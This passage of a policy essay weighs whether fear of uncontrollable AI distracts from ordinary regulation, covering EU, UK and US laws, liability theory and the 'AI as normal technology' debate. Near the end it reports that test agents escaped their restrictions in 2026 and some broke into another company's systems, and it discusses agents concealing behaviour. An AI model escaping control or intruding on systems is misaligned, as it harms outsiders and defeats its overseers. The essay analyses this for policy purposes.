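| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | No agreement in sight |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Late standards and authorities, cost of compliance |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replaced by a narrower law, due in January 2027 | Burden on companies, patchwork of state laws |
| State AI laws generally | Mostly still standing, under federal challenge | Patchwork of state laws, foreign competition |

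None of these officials said that extinction, or the arrival of a new species, was a better use of their time. That is only weak evidence that they weren't distracted, because a distracted legislator wouldn't say so. Their actions are stronger evidence. Distraction should have led them to neglect ordinary regulation, but they spent a great deal of time on it, much of that time weakening the rules. The EU passed a regulation largely to postpone duties it had already enacted, and Colorado's legislators returned to their law in two successive years after passing it.

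Company lobbying and competition with other countries both do more to explain why rules were delayed or dropped than describing AI as a new species does. The two are hard to separate because, as Blaszczyk (2025) describes in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, AI companies routinely cite rivalry with China when they lobby in Washington for less oversight. The result was similar in Europe, where the debate was less about China and more about the cost of compliance.

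A subtler version of the critics' claim is that grand descriptions of AI may do their damage indirectly, by making the AI race seem too important to lose. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that after the first panic, executives began to call Chinese AI a greater security threat than rogue AI, which "encourages momentum over caution". If people think the winner gets a godlike machine, they will see a rule about mortgage software as a poor reason to fall behind.

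I find this plausible as psychology, but the race argument doesn't depend on believing in a godlike machine. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that AI safety campaigners applauded, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it a "profound mistake". According to TheWrap, the think tank warned against letting China lead in "the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades", which is the vocabulary of the normal technology view. The bill was prompted by fear of advanced AI, so the China argument was crowding out frontier oversight as well as ordinary rules. After Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction led Sanders to call senators together that September, Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported the same objection, that slowing American companies could hand China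 an advantage.

### Britain after Bletchley

The critics have stronger evidence from Britain. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier models, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. Three months later the government announced £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. When Labour took office in July 2024, it promised an AI law for developers of the most powerful models. By then the Trades Union Congress had published a complete draft bill on AI at work, but neither government took it up.

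In the UK, the money and the promised law went to frontier AI, and a specific piece of ordinary regulation is missing, but the case doesn't show that the focus on frontier AI caused the gap. The government had already said in July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, that it would leave AI to existing regulators and avoid new legislation, for fear of holding back innovation. It repeated this in a white paper in March 2023, before the Bletchley summit. A Conservative government that disliked new burdens on employers would almost certainly not have taken up a trade union bill, even without a summit on runaway AI.

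Frontier AI didn't get its own law either. Schwab and colleagues found that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute still had no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, but it can't make the companies change anything.

Parliament and the sector regulators were fairly busy in the meantime:

- The Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, makes a company answerable for how an authorised self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the seat from prosecution for it.
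- Another Act passed that month lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies directly for breaking consumer law. As Schwab and colleagues note, the authority also undertook to keep watch on partnerships between developers of large models.
- The medicines regulator opened a scheme for testing AI medical devices.
- In January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs.

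A 2025 data law loosened the restrictions on important decisions made entirely by software, and the government defended the change as good for growth.

The remaining evidence in the British case is the £10 million for regulators. Comparing it with the £100 million overstates the gap because regulators also have their own budgets, but ministers less focused on frontier AI might have given them more. I think this is the most credible example of crowding out in the legislative record, though it concerns money for enforcing rules, not whether the rules exist.

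### What companies gain from grand risks

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Many critics saw the request as strategic. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts it with the approach of the tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. The tobacco companies cast doubt on a danger, whereas AI companies, in his account, fill the debate with future ones. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions", and Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes them as being as much a sales tactic as a sincere forecast.

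A company could gain in two ways. A licence costs roughly the same for a firm with a billion users as for one with none, so it hurts small rivals most. An agency that watches for future superintelligence may also leave current chatbots alone. Emily Bender made the second point again in May 2026, in a BBC interview quoted by Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She paraphrased the companies' message as "look over here" rather than at environmental destruction and exploited labour.

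Companies' responses to California's Senate Bill 1047, which targeted catastrophic risks, are evidence against the view that they talked about catastrophe in order to get rules about it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave it lukewarm support, saying its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

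OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, but no such federal law was close to passing. A cynic could therefore say that the companies wanted the prestige of the warning without any rule, and later events fit that reading fairly well. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's proposals that year for the government's AI plan, as Blaszczyk reads them, amounted to requests for a permissive reading of copyright law and tighter export controls, in the name of "democratic AI". Critics list copyright among AI's present harms, and OpenAI sought relief from copyright law by appealing to freedom and competition rather than the risk of extinction.

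AI companies and their investors also disagree about regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose politicians who favour strict state laws. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has long mocked the idea that AI will kill everyone. Anthropic, whose staff talk about AI as a mysterious creature and about human extinction, supported California's 2025 law on frontier models and gave $20 million to a rival group that backs regulation. The most alarmed company thus seems more willing than others to accept rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alarm were mainly a way to escape them.

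Musk fits the critics' account best. He signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047, but his company later went to court against Colorado's law on discrimination, which covers decisions such as loans. He is only one person, and he has many other reasons to dislike that law, but critics should look for this combination of support for rules on existential risk and legal opposition to ordinary regulation.

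Newport cares less about which motive is real. He writes that companies that don't believe their own warnings are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders, and he considers this as monstrous as a company building something it believes is deadly.

### "National-security actors"

Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hanover, made the critics' legal case most sharply in comments to Business Insider, for a January 2026 article about an essay he had published that week. He said that by presenting themselves as guardians against catastrophe, AI firms "are treated like national-security actors rather than product vendors", and that this weakens liability and discourages ordinary regulation. He gave no example of a company that had escaped liability this way. He proposed applying existing product liability and duty-of-care laws to AI.

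The first half of the claim has become truer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* calls the leading AI companies "architects and instruments of global security" and describes how American forces used AI to sift data in the Persian Gulf war. But the companies gained that position by selling the military something useful. Aircraft makers hold a similar position, although fighter jets are not regarded as a new species.

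The US government hasn't reliably deferred to AI companies that act as guardians of the technology. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

American law does weaken liability for national security work in one situation. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can avoid a product liability claim over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI company that built a targeting system to the Pentagon's specifications might use this defence. It would not protect a company sued by a parent over a child's use of an ordinary chatbot, because the government did not approve the chatbot's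 design.

Cold War analysts settled how much risk society would accept from nuclear systems, but governments have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have instead set weaker thresholds of their own. If so, treating AI companies as national-security actors may give the least protection to people who depend on military systems, where an injured person has the fewest ways to sue.

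## Whether fear of an uncontrollable AI leads to the wrong rules

Officials can have plenty of time for AI and still write bad rules. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject visions of AI as "akin to a separate species". They think this framing makes bad rules more likely, because people who picture AI as an uncontrollable being will try to keep it in very few hands. They argue that this would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

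### From the laboratory to the user

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications that companies build with them, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A method can improve within months, but adoption can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

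AI improves most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But the process took more than two decades, because engineers could not safely let software that drove badly practise on public roads.

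Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If so, companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and an injury, and governments can worry less about the pace of research.

Regulators already oversee many of these chances. The FDA supervises medical devices, and American authorities can revoke a self-driving car company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four such companies. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faces lawsuits over its approach. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success, and that regulation played a small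 but useful part.

Four companies are too few to establish that, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to punish them, partly because tracing a harm to a feed is far harder than tracing a crash to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor also counted the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses among the existing restraints on reckless adoption. The EU has since postponed those rules, so they do less to restrain adoption than they appeared to in 2025.

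Last, they place the main defences downstream of the model, where people use it or are harmed by its use. Suppose a criminal who wants to trick a company's employee into giving away a password has one AI system scan social media for personal details, another pick a target and a third write a persuasive email. Each task is harmless on its own, and the model that writes the email is given nothing that shows whether it is for marketing or fraud. Training the model to refuse to write persuasive emails would obstruct honest businesses, and the criminal could still disguise the request. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work better, and they also stop fraudsters who write their own emails.

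Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to an AI that escapes control. In their account, disaster takes two steps. AI systems become capable enough to gain great power, and people then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely mainly on alignment, which means training systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power systems get. For example, an agent that books travel should have access to a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but not to the company's accounts. They would also use automatic shutdowns, audits and reversible actions.

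### Nonproliferation and resilience

Nonproliferation and resilience lead to different laws. Nonproliferation policy limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls on chips, licences to build large models or a ban on publishing them. Resilience policy prepares society to limit and absorb harm when it occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail and do damage. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If only a few companies could sell powerful models, thousands of products would depend on each model, and a single flaw in it would expose them all. Computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access to models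 that safety research needs.

They also warn that the urge to centralise control could give AI systems more power. For example, a developer might let a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. This could catch some criminals, but it would give the system personal data that it did not need before and that someone else might steal.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They expect the first three to help whatever AI becomes.

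| Aim | Examples | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | Protect the free press, keep labour markets fair | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and capacity | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Prepare for specific harms | Early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, better cyber defences | Still useful |
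| Spread access and control | Publish models openly, promote competition, use several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

A legislator who can't decide which view of AI is right can therefore still adopt most of the list. The hard choices are about the measures in the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these too, but cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

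It is less clear why fear should lead governments to choose nonproliferation. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan offered a political explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares the essay's name. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. The American government is bad at coordinating such work. But a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with little help, and the burden falls on the firms people blame for the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is urgent will probably prefer restrictions because they are quicker, even if they do less good.

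Fear of an uncontrollable AI could plausibly tempt governments to adopt the wrong rules, but Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of this are poor. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a worrying case of state control, but that dispute was not about models escaping control. They also mention American export controls on chips, but observe that countries often restrict exports to stay ahead of rivals. Schwab and colleagues found that governments ban uses of AI more often than capabilities, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would advise.

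Their best historical precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his own program. Court rulings and later executive branch decisions undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Had the restrictions stayed, the public would have lost a great deal. The case is weak evidence about loss of control, though, because nobody feared that encryption software would act on its own.

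Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, and that it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. Chips are the nearest candidate, but chip controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading once people can download a capable model.

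### Whether developers should publish their models

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, making the model "open-weight". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open-weight models help if AI is a normal technology but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

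Consider a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the developer publishes the weights, every hospital can use the model to find and repair its flaws, and every extortion gang can use it to attack. If the developer gives hospitals private access first, they get a head start that lasts until somebody publishes a comparable model. The period in which a hospital is exposed is then:

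E = max(0, T − L)

A well-run hospital that needs six months to make its repairs and gets a four-month head start is exposed for two months instead of six. With the same head start, a poor hospital that needs two years is exposed for 20 months instead of 24.

The example helps explain why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize resilience so much. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so L is small and the larger gains come from reducing T, by paying for repairs that poor hospitals can't afford. But the example also shows that a delay has some value, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The delay is wasted if the developer also withholds the model from the hospitals, because they then can't start their repairs early.

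Publication is also irreversible. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A company that finds its hosted model helping users make a pathogen can change it overnight, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

Concern about pathogens is no longer confined to people who expect superintelligence. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the danger of bioweapons is real, but argue that terrorists also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen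 orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures would also stop terrorists who don't use AI. That is a good reason to screen orders, but not to publish every model, since a government could screen orders and still restrict which models are published.

The two views differ most over an AI with aims of its own. A company can switch off a dangerous model on its own servers, but nobody can switch off every copy once people have downloaded it. People who think this danger is remote will see open weights mainly as a source of competition and research, while those who expect it within ten years will see each release as a permanent decision made on everyone's behalf.

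In practice the gap between the two sides is narrower. The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues. The project expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, but Alexander and his colleagues call it a "strawman" to say that they want to ban open models and leave corporate ones alone. Because they expect companies' private models to become dangerous well before open ones do, they would regulate the companies or seek treaties between countries. They argue that such rules would also reduce the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

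They also doubt that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. They ask whether a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison fits emergencies that call for a single quick order, but it works less well for a software flaw, which thousands of separate organisations have to repair themselves.

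Kapoor and Narayanan respond to such proposals by asking where the restrictions would stop. A treaty that slowed private development would achieve little if anyone could publish an equally capable model, so its supporters would probably have to restrict open weights eventually. The AI Futures Project's answer works only while open models stay behind, and a gap of a few months gives negotiators little time.

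### Replies from people who think AI is abnormal

Alexander and his co-authors think the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor paid too much attention to the careful ones. Hospitals that buy a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff. But in one study, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Adoption led by the boldest users is a serious problem for a theory that relies on existing regulators, because the FDA can delay a company's medical device much more easily than it can stop a doctor from typing a treatment plan into a general chatbot.

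Their answer to the phishing example borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password and some caution with email will stop most criminals, but nothing an ordinary person does will stop Mossad. Email security depends on the attacker having limited resources and the spam filter not working for the attacker. Spy agencies can't rely on these conditions, so they work hard to ensure that their own agents are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI. If the AI systems that defend a network share the attackers' aims, adding more defensive AI won't help.

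Whether this defeats the argument depends on how capable AI becomes. Alexander and his co-authors accept that downstream controls are valuable while systems are near human level, and might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They also object to charts that rank species and AI on a single scale of intelligence, because humans owe their power more to technology than to their brains. Alexander and his co-authors answer that such a scale may be too crude to compare Mozart with Einstein but can still be right about large differences, such as the one between Mozart and a tree shrew.

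The two groups also disagree about acting on uncertain dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero, and they don't think governments should restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that are little more than personal judgements. Alexander and his co-authors reply that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly better founded. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. They also recall early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for. That example is selective, though they do mention the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a possible counterexample. They answer that uncertainty is no reason to behave as if one were sure of being safe.

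In a second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helens concedes much of the argument about speed but denies that it makes AI normal. She argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. She doubts that AI belongs in the same category as electricity, because electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking.

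Yet Helens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. She thinks the United States and its allies can't risk slowing their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks, precisely because AI is abnormal. Her most concrete worry is biological weapons, and it assumes only that AI makes a human attacker's work easier. Her position weakens the link Narayanan and Kapoor rely on between how people see AI and which rules they favour. A person can believe that AI is a break in human history and still prefer resilience, or believe that it is a tool and still want to keep it from terrorists.

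In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. The *AI 2027* camp agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed.

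The signatories also agreed on many policies. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They would not let current AI control critical systems, and they would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Three of the *AI 2027* authors each gave a year by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of arriving: 2030, 2033 and 2035. People who expect superintelligence that soon can evidently support rules that Narayanan and Kapoor also want, so the fear doesn't have to lead to the wrong rules. The two sides still disagree mainly about the fourth row of the table above and about how much to rely on alignment.

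### The predictions in 2026

The forecast of slow economic change has been fairly accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found in 2026 that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But we can't use these figures to tell which of the two views is right, because the *AI 2027* authors also expected, in the joint statement, that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still in work.

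Software is an exception. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. By 2026, according to Helens, some companies were writing very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90 per cent of its own code. This fits the claim that adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm, because programmers can test code quickly and usually undo their mistakes. It also means that AI was adopted early in the industry that builds it, where the AI Futures Project had said speed would matter most.

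Both camps underestimated AI's abilities in at least one field. Their joint statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, that prediction was out of date within months. Helens points to an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

The prediction about cybersecurity matters more for the choice of rules, because resilience depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems before attackers do. The history of fuzzers supported their argument, since these tools became mainly defensive even though anyone can download them. Programmers have long used fuzzers to feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and have found flaws this way at a scale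 no human could match.

However, finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and they saw a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They recalled that early internet worms had done billions of dollars of damage before defences improved.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) went further in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, writing that AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that the evidence already justified urgent action. They were not certain that attackers would gain the advantage. But they admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. Their prediction that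 defenders would benefit more is therefore unproven, and they have become less confident in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan were also wrong to claim that AI's risks arise when it is deployed and not when it is developed. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their restrictions, and some of OpenAI's broke into another company's systems. No customer had used the agents yet, so a rule about how banks or hospitals use AI would not have prevented this. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions.

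Kapoor and Narayanan still favour control over alignment, and the incidents partly support them. Security specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting ordinary precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods would have prevented the most prominent break-in. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, although liability has limits. They also want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, so that safety tools get used. Such standards would bind developers before they had sold anything, so this position is much closer to frontier oversight than their original emphasis on deployment was.

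They are somewhat reassured that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They think this supports their expectation that dangerous abilities will develop gradually enough for people to notice. But any agents that hid their behaviour well would be missing from the evidence, so the incidents can't show how common successful concealment is.

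### The restatement of November 2026

On 10 November Kapoor and Narayanan founded STABL, a nonprofit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani, and the three restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They now treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and they argue that resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, "must become central".

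They also take seriously recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. Narayanan and Kapoor treated this mostly as a side issue in 2025. STABL plans to test for it with long, open-ended research tasks, because AI has advanced much faster on tasks whose results are easy to check. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The founders plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could give governments a warning if their view begins to look wrong.

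Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and another for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. They argue that many AI chief executives ignore the obstacles, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep people safe.

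Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay, but ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster without making it less safe.

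## What ordinary regulation cannot reach

By the autumn of 2026, even Kapoor and Narayanan wanted standards that would bind AI companies before they sold anything. Defenders of the alarm about AI argue more broadly that some dangers fall outside consumer protection, product liability and sectoral rules, so time officials spend on frontier oversight provides protection that more time on ordinary rules could not. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others.

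### Models that nobody has bought

Developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, and they may never sell some of them. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 had no customers yet. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that product liability applies only to those who sell or distribute a product, so it would not have helped anyone the agents harmed.

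Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a company that keeps a model to itself and uses it to advertise its other chatbots on message boards. Its replies affirm a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the company never sold the model, though he might have had one if the company had sold it as a chatbot. Product liability also fails if a thief steals a badly guarded model, and almost certainly if a company publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive.

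The closest existing rule is negligence, the general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. It doesn't require a sale, and it can apply even when a thief causes the harm. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The brother could therefore sue for negligence, so the gap is narrower than it first looks.

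Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial losses, so a company that spends a month cleaning up after a break-in may struggle to recover the cost. The victim must also prove that the developer was careless, which is hard because the developer's staff understand the model far better than anyone else. Many of the outside experts who could testify used to work for the developers or need their permission to study the models.

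Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability gives developers a reason not to look for danger. A memo warning that a model might escape is useful to engineers, but plaintiffs can also use it against the company in court. Every industry has this problem, but it matters more in AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. A legal duty to investigate, with outsiders checking the work, would remove the advantage of not knowing. Ordinary regulation does not generally impose such a duty for models that a company keeps to itself.

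### Abilities that belong to no industry

No sectoral regulator is responsible for a model's general ability to write malicious code or run a fraud. The closest ordinary rules cover how people use a model. Fraud, for example, is illegal with or without help from AI.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that rules on how AI is used are necessary but not enough. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law deals only with uses, the police have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer has little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Ball calls it unjust to leave the whole burden to law enforcement and the taxpayer.

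He lists several tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for sabotage, making safeguards hard to bypass, watching for illicit requests and letting the government test a model before release. A bank that rents the model can do none of these properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is a partial answer, since one request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the person making it is a criminal. But a developer that hosts the model may notice thousands of similar requests from one account, a pattern that no single victim's email filter can detect.

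Experts mostly agree that developers should act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, but gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if nobody introduced new safeguards.

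That number calls for some caution, since a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and the experts gave all 24 risks a chance of more than 5 per cent even with reasonable safeguards. Their answers about responsibility are more useful here, because they would make sense even if the true chances were much lower.

Ball's own remedy is for a government commission to license private organisations that would set safety standards and audit developers each year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an organisation neglected its job, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Ball hopes that this would stop developers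 from flocking to the most lenient organisation.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, because a network with so many uses could not survive if it had to pay for every misuse. The comparison is weaker when a model helps plan the fraud, since a telephone line never does that. Ball would keep liability for a model that escapes from its developer and harms outsiders, and he would leave consumer protection and civil rights law unchanged.

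Even so, victims of those 10,000 frauds would lose the one defendant likely to have money. Frontier oversight would replace part of ordinary liability by agreement, which is an unusually direct form of crowding out. The person who proposed this trade thinks of AI as infrastructure, so people can arrive at it without describing AI as a species.

### A company worth less than the damage

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also described an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may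 build the station when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

For a company that cares only about money:

expected liability = p × min(H, A)

Here p is the chance of an accident in a given year, H is the harm it would cause, and A is what the company owns. Once H exceeds A, further increases in H make no difference to the company.

Suppose an AI firm worth $50 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year on safety.

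| Expected cost per year | Without the spending | With the spending | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Liability for the firm | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Spending $200 million would bring society $500 million in benefits. But it would leave the firm $175 million worse off, so if the firm considers only its own finances, it won't reduce the danger.

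The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts treated the $200 million precaution as proper care, taking it would save the firm the full $50 million. Shavell showed that negligence therefore gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it. In this example, though, the firm would still save much less than the $200 million it would spend on the precaution.

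Ramakrishnan's own illustration has the same difficulty. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $200 million safety programme would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent, and he suggests that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt it. A $10 million programme would leave the chance at 1 per cent, with an expected liability of $50 million. Even if courts demanded the expensive programme, the developer would expect to save $140 million by choosing the cheap one and risking bankruptcy.

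Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Executives don't want to kill people or lose their careers. Google's parent company is also worth trillions of dollars, so a $100 billion judgment would not bankrupt it. But a company's market value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed compensation. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might gamble on a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

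### Charging for near misses

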